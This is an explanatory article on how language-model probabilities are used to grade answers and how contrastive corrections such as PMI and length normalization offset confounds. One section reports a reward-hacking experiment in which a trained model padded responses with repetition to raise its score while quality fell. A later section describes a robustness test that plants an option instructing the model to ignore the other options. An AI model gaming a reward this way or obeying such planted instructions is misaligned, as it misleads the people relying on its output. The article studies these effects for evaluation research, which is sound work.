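# Likelihood-based scoring in automated evaluation: its confounds and contrastive corrections

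## How a language model's probability becomes a grade

Likelihood-based scoring grades text by the probability that a language model assigns to it after a given prompt. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compute the probability of each option and take the highest, without having the model write anything. The same method can compare two chatbot replies or supply a reward during training. The evaluator wants to measure *merit*, meaning correctness or quality, but the probability also varies with *confounds*, which are properties that have little to do with merit, such as the length of the answer or how common its words are. A common remedy is to subtract a second score, taken from a prompt with less content or from another model. Any score formed this way is a *contrastive correction*.

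### Tokens and the likelihood score

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The chain rule of probability extends this to a whole answer: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Evaluators add logarithms instead of multiplying, because long products become tiny. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens,

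$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

This sum is the *likelihood score*. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing library computes it. The library joins the prompt and answer, runs the model once over the joined text, and picks out the log-probability of each answer token at its position.

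Suppose "whirlpool bath" splits into three tokens with invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.0072, and the score is the natural logarithm of that product, about −4.93. Scores are never above zero, and a score nearer zero means a more probable answer.

The standard formula above doesn't account for two details. Most tokenizers treat "17" with a leading space and "17" without one as different tokens, with very different probabilities. The product also gives the probability that the model's text *begins* with $y$, so the figure for "1" includes every case in which the text continues to "17". *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how models answer requests for a random number, handles both by summing over the two spellings and multiplying by the probability that the model stops after the number.

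### Cloze and lettered formats

Evaluators put multiple-choice questions to a model in two main formats. In the *cloze format*, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option as a continuation. In the *lettered format*, the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also test a hybrid, which lists the options in the prompt but still scores their full text. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, points out that the cloze format cannot properly handle an option like "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

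The choice of format can matter more than the choice of model. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) averaged the accuracy of 22 models on eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% in the lettered format and 41.5% in the cloze format. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a scene, accuracy was higher in the cloze format, at 70.8% compared with 34.4% in the lettered format.

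The scoring format can even change the direction of an effect. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 4-bit precision and tested it on 2,000 items that pair a correct answer with a false one. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points under cloze scoring averaged per token, but lowered it by 13.6 points under lettered scoring. All their models had fewer than two billion parameters, and models that small often handle lettered questions badly, so the difference between formats is probably smaller in larger models.

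Which format works better also depends on the model's stage of training. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in text. An *instruction-tuned* model has been trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human preferences between responses. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model is trained to produce plausible text, which is correct only incidentally. For example, a textbook may print a wrong answer after "Answer:" to explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a prompt in the same way is doing what it was trained to do.

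*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) compared GPT-3, a base model, with its instruction-tuned descendant on science questions. Tuning barely changed the score with the best cloze variant, from 57.4% to 58.4%, but nearly doubled the score with letters, from 41.4% to 77.4%. Current practice reflects this difference between base and tuned models. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in over 100 languages, uses cloze probabilities for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones.

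### What a judge outputs

A *judge* is any model that grades or ranks answers. Scoring a fixed list of options, as above, is the simplest way to use one.

Another way is to show the judge an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the verdict token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula. If $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at the verdict position, and $V_{\rm YES}$ and $V_{\rm NO}$ collect the tokens that express each verdict, then

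$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\rm YES}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\rm YES}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{\rm NO}} q(v)}.$$

The result is a graded number, whereas a written verdict is only yes or no. But the formula discards all the probability that belongs to neither verdict, which is sometimes nearly all of it. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Three Qwen3 judges would not have started their answer with a verdict token on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a verdict from the first token on those pairs, it reversed 89.7% of the time after they swapped the order of the responses, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge write out its answer. Accuracy hardly changed (by less than one point in seven of ten conditions), so checking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

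Letting the judge reason before its verdict creates a different problem, because the written reasoning already commits it to an answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the verdict token then only repeats that answer. The token's probability therefore carries little information about how close the decision was.

Judges can also score a whole free-text response by its likelihood. In training, the scored text is often a reference answer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) have a model write out its reasoning, then reward the model with the log-probability of the reference answer given that reasoning. On mathematics problems, this worked at least as well as rewarding correct final answers, and it also works for long answers that no program can check. Likelihood evidently carries a lot of information about quality,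 at least when the scored text is already known to be good.

The remaining option is to train a model specifically to give rewards. An *explicit reward model* is a language model with an added output layer that gives each response one number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the standard training loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

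$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so their absolute level has no meaning. An *implicit reward* needs no added layer. It comes from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs directly. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, describes it as proportional to the difference between the log-probability of the response under the trained model and under the reference model that training started from. It is thus a contrastive correction from the outset.

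Most of these methods need access to token probabilities, which Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces do not provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, had to use written answers to evaluate closed models. Likelihood scoring is therefore most common with open-weight models and in developers' own training runs.

### What else moves the score

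*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment in which responses became more likely as their quality fell. The researchers trained a model with a bonus for responses to which a reference model assigned a high average log-probability per token. That average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Mean length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so training with the bonus encouraged it.

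Repetition is an extreme case. Four confounds turn up in ordinary grading.

**Surface-form competition** is the splitting of probability among different wordings of one idea. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense. In the cloze format, however, the model spreads its probability over every possible string, and "bathtub" takes a large share. Because probabilities sum to one, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". A model can therefore put most of its probability on words for a bath and still rank "whirlpool bath" below "cup".

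**Length** lowers the score because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. If every token has probability 0.5, a two-token answer scores 0.25 and a six-token answer scores about 0.016, even though the model predicted every token equally well.

**Word frequency** affects scores because some wordings are improbable after almost any question. Robinson and colleagues imagine a question asking which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. The correct quotation may score below the others because its English is archaic. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" scores higher when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A." An answer's probability without the question is its *prior*. Rarity and competition often occur together, and both lower the score of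 "whirlpool bath", but rarity depends only on the wording, while competition depends on how many other good wordings the question has.

**Habitual labels and positions** affect the lettered format and verdict tokens most. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and "A" got the highest probability. When they reversed the order, so that "A" stood for French beans, "A" still got the highest probability. Instruction tuning can strengthen habits of this kind. Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and 30, a question with no better or worse answers. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B spread its probability fairly evenly. The tuned version, when its reply was started with "Answer:", put nearly all of it on 17. The most probable number varied from model to model, but tuning made the distribution less even in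 all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari compared.

### Subtracting a second score

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer becomes once the question is given:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}.$$

Rearranging the definition gives an identity:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P(y) + \mathrm{PMI}(x, y).$$

For any model and any answer, the likelihood score is exactly the sum of the answer's score without the question and the change in score from adding the question. The algebra doesn't establish that the first part is noise, and much of the disagreement about contrastive corrections is over whether it is.

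In the same invented example, suppose "coffee cup" has probability 0.010 after the question and "whirlpool bath" has 0.0072, so the cup has the higher raw score. Suppose also that their priors are 0.001 and 0.00002. The question then makes the cup 10 times more probable and the bath 360 times more probable. Their PMI scores are about 2.3 and 5.9, so the bath ranks first under PMI.

PMI is one case of a more general corrected score,

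$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log Q(y),$$

where $Q$ is the probability of the answer under a *counter-hypothesis*, the alternative condition whose score the evaluator subtracts, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. If $Q(y)$ is the prior $P(y)$, the identity turns this into

$$S(y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x, y) + (1 - \lambda) \log P(y).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the prior counts in full, and at $\lambda = 1$ it drops out. Above 1 it counts negatively, so wordings score higher for being rare. This is one form of *over-correction*, an adjustment so large that it reverses the original bias.

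The main corrections differ in what they use for $Q$. All three below have $\lambda = 1$ in their basic form.

| Correction | What $Q(y)$ is | What changes between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | The same model's probability for the answer with no question, often after a stub such as "the answer is:" | The question |
| Contextual calibration | The same model's probability for the label when a content-free input such as "N/A" replaces the real one | The input being classified |
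| Implicit reward | The reference model's probability for the response to the same prompt | The model |

*Calibration* here means shifting label scores to offset a measured bias, rather than the more familiar matching of confidence to accuracy. Holtzman and colleagues describe contextual calibration as making a fixed set of labels equally likely when the input is empty. If the adjustment only rescales, it divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the empty input, which is subtraction on the log scale. For the implicit reward, $Q$ depends on both the prompt and the response, and a positive constant multiplies the whole difference without changing the ranking.

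*Length normalization*, the most common correction, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, characters or bytes in the answer, whereas the methods in the table subtract. In the example where every token has probability 0.5, both answers score −0.69 per token, so the penalty for length disappears. Length normalization does not remove the penalty for rare words.

Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions have in common. Some of this is confound, such as the low probability of an archaic phrase with or without the question. Some of it may be merit, because people write true things more often than false ones, which can raise a true answer's prior. Subtracting the prior removes this along with the effect of common wording. A bias that appears in only one condition remains. For example, if a model favors "A" only when real options are present, an empty input will not reveal that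 preference, and the corrected score will still contain it. Evaluating any choice of $Q$ and $\lambda$ therefore means asking how much confound and how much merit the subtraction removes, and which biases it leaves in the score.

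## Dividing out the answer's prior probability

Holtzman and colleagues make the main case for dividing out the prior in full. They argue that a multiple-choice question is about which *idea* is right, but a likelihood score measures the probability of one particular *string*. Dividing by the prior should remove the effect of the wording and leave the effect of the question.

### How the ratio cancels the wording

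With new invented numbers for the bath question, "puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and a prior of 0.002, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. The ratios are 2 and 100, so PMI again ranks "whirlpool bath" first.

A little algebra explains why this should help with surface-form competition. Suppose each answer $y$ expresses a single idea $c$. The probability of the answer is then the probability of the idea, multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to this wording:

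$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c, x)}{P(c)\,P(y \mid c)}.$$

If the wording's share is the same with and without the question, it cancels, and the ratio is $P(c \mid x)/P(c)$. In the example, suppose the idea of a bath has probability 0.2 with the question and 0.002 without it, and "whirlpool bath" takes 0.5% of that probability in both cases. This gives the 0.001 and 0.00001 above. If "bathtub" takes 60%, its probabilities are 0.12 and 0.0012. Its raw score is far higher than that of "whirlpool bath", but both wordings have a ratio of 100.

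The cancellation is exact only if the question doesn't change how a given idea is likely to be worded. A question in archaic English, for instance, probably raises the share of archaic wordings. The ratio also divides by the prior of the idea itself, $P(c)$, which makes the score worse if that prior reflects the idea's merit and better if it doesn't.

The ratio isn't a probability either. Converting it to one would require summing it over every possible string, which *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes as requiring too much computation. The sum would also be unreliable, because language models often give poor estimates for rare tokens. PMI can rank the options for one question, but it doesn't give the chance that the top option is right.

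### The domain premise

The prior, $P(y)$, is harder to measure than it appears from the formula. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to continue documents, and that training doesn't teach them how probable an isolated phrase is. Many answer options are also extremely rare on the web pages they learned from. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of $P(y)$ varied wildly as a result.

Their solution is a *domain premise*, a short string that tells the model what kind of text comes next without giving it the question. Usually it is just the end of the prompt. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has prompts such as "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". Here the domain premise is "because", so the prior becomes the probability of the option as a cause of something, whatever that something is. For CommonsenseQA, the test that contains the bath question, the domain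 premise is "? the answer is:". The corrected score, *domain-conditional PMI*, is

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\mathrm{domain}}).$$

Computing it requires a second run of the model for each option, but no training and no labelled examples.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had already divided each answer's probability by its probability after the string "A:". According to Holtzman and colleagues, it reported this for only three of more than 20 datasets (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE) and did not compare the results with its usual length-normalized scores. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, adds that the GPT-3 team chose between the two methods by checking which did better on labelled development questions. Kumar objects because a *zero-shot* test,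 one with no worked examples in the prompt, should not depend on labelled data.

### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues ran zero-shot tests on 16 splits of 13 datasets, with four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared PMI with the raw likelihood score, with length normalization, and with a baseline that leaves out the question and picks the option most probable after the domain premise.

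PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on model size. Its lead was smallest for the largest GPT-3, where length normalization came second and was best or tied on 18.75%. The table gives that model's accuracy on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Question-free | Raw | Length-normalized | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
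| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| TREC (type of question) | 22.6% | 47.2% | 25.4% | 58.4% |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 47.3% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 64.3% |
| COPA | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| RACE, high school (reading exams) | 22.2% | 42.4% | 43.3% | 43.7% |

The largest gain is on OpenBookQA, where the question-free baseline is right only 10.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The correct options in this dataset therefore tend to be improbable strings, which is when dividing by the prior should help most. PMI does not consistently win on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy or BoolQ, where the prior seems to have a different effect.

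PMI's advantage does not depend on a single prompt. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, and PMI had the highest average at every model size. Its lead was 12.5 points for the largest GPT-2 but only 2.3 for the largest GPT-3, where the standard deviation across prompts was about 15 points. With four worked examples in the prompt, PMI still did better overall, but raw scoring beat it on SST-2 for two of the models.

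I would treat these numbers as history.

Both families are base models from 2019 and 2020, so the results don't show whether the advantage holds for instruction-tuned models or at earlier points in a model's training. Later practice is more selective. *OLMES*, which uses "Answer:" as its domain premise, restricts PMI to datasets with a strong reason to use it, because the second run takes extra compute. It also does not use PMI to correct a model's bias toward "yes" or "no", on the grounds that a capable model should be able to produce such common words without this correction.

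### COPA Flipped

Better accuracy alone doesn't establish that surface-form competition was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues therefore designed an experiment that removes the competition. It relies on a symmetry in PMI:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}.$$

The question $x$ is the same for every option, so $P(x)$ is constant, and ranking options by PMI should give the same order as ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. Holtzman and colleagues call the second method *scoring by premise*. Most questions don't read naturally after their answers, but COPA items can be reversed. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" becomes "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". The model scores the same text, "the bar closed", once after "It was 3 AM so" and once after "It was crowded so", and the evaluator picks the option that makes it more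 probable.

In the original order, GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the better answer, "it was 3 AM". It also gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two answers are nearly identical. In the flipped version, the bar's closing had a log-probability of about −12 after either time, which was higher than after "it was crowded".

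On the whole flipped dataset, raw scoring, length normalization and PMI had identical accuracy at every model size (83.6% for the largest GPT-3). The scored text is the same for both options, so its length and prior are also the same, and dividing both scores by the same number or subtracting the same number from both cannot change their order. The three methods would therefore have tied regardless of what caused PMI's gains on the original dataset. The question-free baseline got 50%, which is chance, because it gives both options the same score.

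Comparing raw scoring before and after the flip is more informative. If competition was lowering raw scoring's accuracy, flipping should raise it to about the level that PMI reached on the original items. Accuracy rose at four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same at one and fell at three, including the two largest. Averaged over all eight, raw scoring got 71.9% on the original items and 72.7% on the flipped ones. PMI got 74.8% on the original items, so flipping recovered only about a quarter of PMI's gain.

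Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original phrasing is more natural and that "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. These differences may well explain the shortfall, but they mean that the flip changed more than the competition. It also equalized length and word frequency, so even a full recovery would not have shown that competition was the cause. The experiment supports the broader claim that the wording of options distorts raw scores, but only weakly supports the narrower claim that competition causes the distortion.

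Malkin, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, offer a different explanation. They argue that because a model is trained to predict the next word from contexts of many lengths, all weighted equally, it becomes too sensitive to recent words and not sensitive enough to distant ones. The domain premise is the most recent part of the prompt, so subtracting the answer's score given the premise alone strengthens the influence of the question.

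Their evidence comes from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, so no unlisted wording can take probability from the right answer. Subtracting half of each word's log-probability given only the last 11 tokens still raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 57.3% to 73.5%. This kind of correction must therefore address something besides competition.

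### Scoring by premise as a method

Scoring by premise can also be used on its own. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used it for text classification in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. To classify the review "A three-hour cinema master class", they compared its probability after "It was great" with its probability after "It was terrible". By Bayes' rule, this would pick the same label as PMI if the model's probabilities were consistent in both directions, but a real model's are not.

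With GPT-2 Large and no worked examples, neither method was consistently better than the other. On SST-2, raw scoring got 63.0%, a PMI-style ratio 80.3% and scoring by premise 77.1%. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, raw scoring got 32.3%, the ratio 37.6% and scoring by premise 51.4%. Both methods did worse than raw scoring on TREC.

When the researchers supplied 16 labelled examples, the best version of scoring by premise beat the best version of scoring the label by 3.1 points on average, and by 7.2 points in the worst case across label wordings and samples of examples. Min and colleagues attribute this to stability, and suggest that having to predict every word of the input gives the model more to learn from when examples are scarce.

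### How much of the prior to subtract

PMI subtracts the whole prior for every question. Two variants keep the same two scores but change $\lambda$, the weight on the prior.

Kumar starts from a requirement: when the context is neutral, all options should score equally. Subtracting the neutral score in full meets it, and gives the same formula as domain-conditional PMI. But Kumar doubts that the bias is equally strong after every question, since an informative question may leave the model less dependent on the prior. *Answer-level calibration* therefore scales the subtraction:

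$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - g(x, x_0)\,\log P(y \mid x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the neutral context and $g$ lies between 0 and 1. To find $g$, the evaluator takes the model's probabilities for the first answer token, over the whole vocabulary, once after the question and once after the neutral context. One way to compare the two distributions, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, multiplies the two probabilities of each token, takes the square root and adds up the results. If the question leaves the prediction unchanged, $g$ is 1 and the whole prior comes off. If the two distributions have no overlap, $g$ is 0 and the raw score stands.

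With the largest GPT-2, scaling the subtraction kept most of the benefit of PMI and avoided its worst failure. On PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, subtracting the full prior cut accuracy from 70.7% to 60.0%, whereas scaled subtraction got 70.8%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 37.2% with raw scoring, 47.9% with full subtraction and 49.7% with scaled subtraction. On ARC-Easy, scaled subtraction did slightly worse than raw scoring (56.5% against 58.3%), although an alternative measure of overlap reached 60.0%. Choosing between such measures would again require labelled questions.

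Whitammer and colleagues accept that cost and fit the coefficient. *Coherence boosting* ranks options by

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \alpha \log P(y \mid x_{\mathrm{short}}),$$

where $x_{\mathrm{short}}$ is the prompt without its main content. The coefficient $\alpha$ is simply $-\lambda$, so a value of −1 gives PMI. The researchers chose the best value for each dataset on labelled questions and then measured accuracy on others. The table gives averages over 15 datasets.

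| Model | Raw | PMI | Fitted coefficient | Average fitted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 40.3% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 1.39 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 59.6% | 62.4% | 66.7% | 0.73 |

Fitting $\lambda$ gave about twice the gain from PMI, or more, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to PMI, which uses no labels. For the largest GPT-3 model, the fitted values ranged from 1.91 on CommitmentBank, a test of what a text implies, to −0.16 on a news classification task, where the best setting added a small part of the prior instead of subtracting it. On PIQA, subtracting the whole prior cut that model's accuracy from 79.3% to 66.3%, while the fitted value of 0.60 gave 78.9%, about the same as raw scoring. No single $\lambda$ suits every dataset. The average fitted value was smaller for larger models, which suggests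 that they need less correction.

The prompt and stub also matter. On HellaSwag, Whitammer and colleagues found that PMI raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 59.2% to 62.7%, while Holtzman and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The shortened prompt in coherence boosting, unlike the one Holtzman and colleagues used, may contain details of the individual question, which changes what the subtraction removes.

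### Adjusting for the largest possible gain

PMI also puts common answers at a disadvantage. A probability cannot exceed one, so an answer's PMI cannot exceed $-\log P(y)$, which is lower for more common answers. Suppose a question raises one answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The ratios are 9 and 100, so PMI picks the second answer, even though the first is 9,000 times as likely under the model.

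Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, divide the gain by its maximum. For a question $q$ and listed options $C$, their *normalized probability shift by the question* (NPSQ) is

$$\mathrm{NPSQ}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid q, C) - \log P(y \mid C)}{-\log P(y \mid C)}.$$

The score is 0 if the question makes no difference and 1 if it makes the answer certain. In the example above, the two answers score 0.95 and 0.33, so the first now ranks higher. In the cloze format there is no $C$, and the formula reduces to PMI divided by $-\log P(y)$. A 2025 version of the same paper introduced this simpler form as ANPMI.

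The 2025 version includes a clear case of over-correction by PMI. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, in the lettered format, Llama 3.1 8B gave "A" the highest prior of the four letters and "C" the lowest. PMI chose "A" for only 12.4% of questions and "C" for 33.3%, while ANPMI chose them for 18.0% and 29.7%. If the correct letters are spread fairly evenly, ANPMI reduced the over-correction but did not eliminate it.

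Cho and colleagues also measured how often the options alone decide the answer. For each question, they took the two highest-scoring options and split the difference between their scores into the part present without the question and the part the question added. With likelihood scores, the part present without the question was larger for roughly 50% to 60% of decisions in the cloze format and 20% to 40% in the lettered and hybrid formats. Length normalization did not reduce these shares. Under NPSQ, the part present without the question is always zero. This follows from the formula, as it does for PMI, so it is not evidence that the score measures understanding.

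They tested robustness more directly by replacing one wrong option with an irrelevant sentence. When the sentence was "Hello, everyone.", raw cloze scoring with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose it for 93% of HellaSwag questions, and accuracy fell by 54 points. NPSQ chose it for less than 0.2% of questions. In the lettered format, the planted option was an instruction to ignore the other options, with a letter named as the best answer. On MMLU, 27.5% of raw predictions switched to the planted option, compared with 10.1% under NPSQ.

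These tests did not include plain PMI. A greeting is presumably about as probable without the question as with it, so it would probably get a low PMI score too. The cloze results are therefore good evidence for subtracting the prior, but they don't show that the division adds anything.

NPSQ gave higher accuracy than likelihood scoring in the cloze format and slightly lower accuracy in the lettered and hybrid formats. In the cloze format on MMLU, preferences among the options alone accounted for wrong answers to 35.6% of questions and right answers to 16.4%. In the lettered format they accounted for wrong answers to 9.6% and right answers to 14.1%, so removing them lost more correct answers than it gained. Cho and colleagues regard the lower accuracy figures as a truer measure of comprehension, which assumes that a preference formed without the question is never knowledge worth crediting.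 Their 2025 version allows for exceptions. It suggests that raw probability may be the better score for ToxiGen, which tests whether a model avoids harmful responses whatever the prompt, because the model's prior is part of what the test is meant to measure.

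## Adjusting for length and word frequency

A narrower approach than PMI corrects only for length and word frequency, on the assumption that these two confounds cause most of the bias. It takes little compute, because an evaluator can count tokens or look up word frequencies without running the model a second time. It is also less likely to remove real quality from the score, because it leaves the rest of the prior in place. However, it is hard to decide how large each adjustment should be.

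### Tokens, characters and bytes

Suppose one answer is 14 characters long and has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5 each. Another is 20 characters long and has six tokens at −0.8 each.

| Score | Two-token answer | Six-token answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | −3.0 | −4.8 | Two-token |
| Per token | −1.5 | −0.8 | Six-token |
| Per character | −0.21 | −0.24 | Two-token |

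The first answer is about six times as probable as the second, so it has the higher raw total. Averaging per token puts the second answer ahead, but averaging per character puts the first ahead again because the second answer's tokens are short.

Token averages also depend on how a model's tokenizer splits the text. A second model might give each answer the same total as the first model did but split the longer answer into only three tokens. That answer would then average −1.6 per token, and the first answer would score higher, even though the totals are unchanged. Byte normalization avoids this problem because a byte count depends only on the text. For this reason, EleutherAI, the research group behind the testing library that Biderman and colleagues describe, reports raw and byte-normalized accuracy but not token-normalized accuracy.

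Character counts don't depend on the tokenizer either. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, each letter in plain English takes one byte, so characters and bytes give the same result. But "é" takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, so the choice between them can change how options rank in other languages.

Neither token averages nor character averages are always better. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small language models, found that character averages often ranked answers better than token averages on HellaSwag and PIQA. For models trained to output the answer's label, token averages often did better.

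Qian and colleagues compared character normalization with raw scores and PMI on 26 models of two billion parameters each. They preferred scoring methods whose results rose steadily during training, were well above chance and ranked the models consistently. These criteria reward stability, so a biased score can still meet them. Character normalization won 55% of its comparisons. PMI did best at separating scores from chance, where it won 66%, and worst at tracking progress in training, where it won 18%. On three larger models, with seven to nine billion parameters, PMI won only 17% of the comparisons on separating scores from chance.

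### Token count as a stand-in for word frequency

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalization, or averaging, may often do well partly because it also corrects for frequency. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces. Common words end up as single tokens while rare words stay in several pieces, so frequencies vary less among tokens than among words.

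The *unigram probability* of a text is the product of its tokens' frequencies, ignoring order and context. In the extreme case where every token has the same frequency $f$, the log unigram probability of an answer with $n$ tokens would be $n \log f$, which is proportional to the answer's length.

This would make length normalization a close relative of the prior-based scores. Suppose the log prior is also proportional to length, so that $\log P(y) = -kn$ for some positive $k$. The cloze form of NPSQ, which divides PMI by its largest possible value, then becomes

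$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)}{-\log P(y)} = 1 + \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{kn}.$$

This ranks the options in the same order as the average log-probability per token. However, token count is at best a rough substitute for the prior, and Cho and colleagues found length-normalized likelihood less robust than NPSQ to changes in the options.

### When averaging goes too far

Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that length normalization often over-corrects, replacing a bias toward short answers with a bias toward long ones. The size of either bias depends on the distribution of option lengths. For example, if all the options have the same number of tokens, raw and token-normalized scores always rank them the same way.

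A simple model shows how both biases can arise. Suppose the first token of an answer has log-probability $a$, and each later token has a higher log-probability $b$, because the opening makes the rest easier to predict. Then

$$\log P(y \mid x) = a + b(n-1), \qquad \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{n} = b + \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

Suppose the first token of an answer has log-probability $a = -4.0$ and each later token has $b = -0.5$. A two-token answer then totals −4.5 and a six-token answer totals −6.5. The answers differ only in length, but the raw score favors the short one by 2.0. Averaging per token gives −2.25 and −1.08, which favors the long one because its low-probability first token is averaged with more high-probability tokens.

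In this model, averaging removes the length bias only if the first token is as predictable as the rest ($a = b$), and the raw score has no length bias only if later tokens are certain ($b = 0$). Real answers usually fall between these two cases, so the raw score tends to favor short answers and the average tends to favor long ones.

Oostermeijer's alternative, *Bayesian accuracy*, computes the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior over answer length, which is an assumption about how long the right answer is likely to be. The method removes length effects that are linear in the number of tokens, and it needs no extra runs of the model. Oostermeijer measured less length bias with it than with raw or length-normalized accuracy, across benchmarks and with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

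The general idea is easiest to see in a textbook version, which need not match Oostermeijer's exact formula. Let $q(n)$ be the probability that the model's scoring implicitly gives to length $n$, and let $\pi(n)$ be the evaluator's own assumption about the length of the right answer. The corrected score is

$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log q(n) + \log \pi(n).$$

This is a contrastive correction whose counter-hypothesis contains only the answer's length. If $q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor with each token, and the evaluator assigns all lengths equal probability, the formula amounts to adding a fixed bonus $c$ per token. In the simple model above, a bonus of 0.5 brings both answers to −3.5 and removes the bias.

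In the example at the start of this section, the two answers score $-3.0 + 2c$ and $-4.8 + 6c$, so the longer one wins whenever the bonus $c$ is above 0.45. Choosing a bonus at least makes the assumption about length explicit, whereas averaging leaves it implicit. Reducing length bias doesn't always make a score more accurate, because on some tests the right answers are longer.

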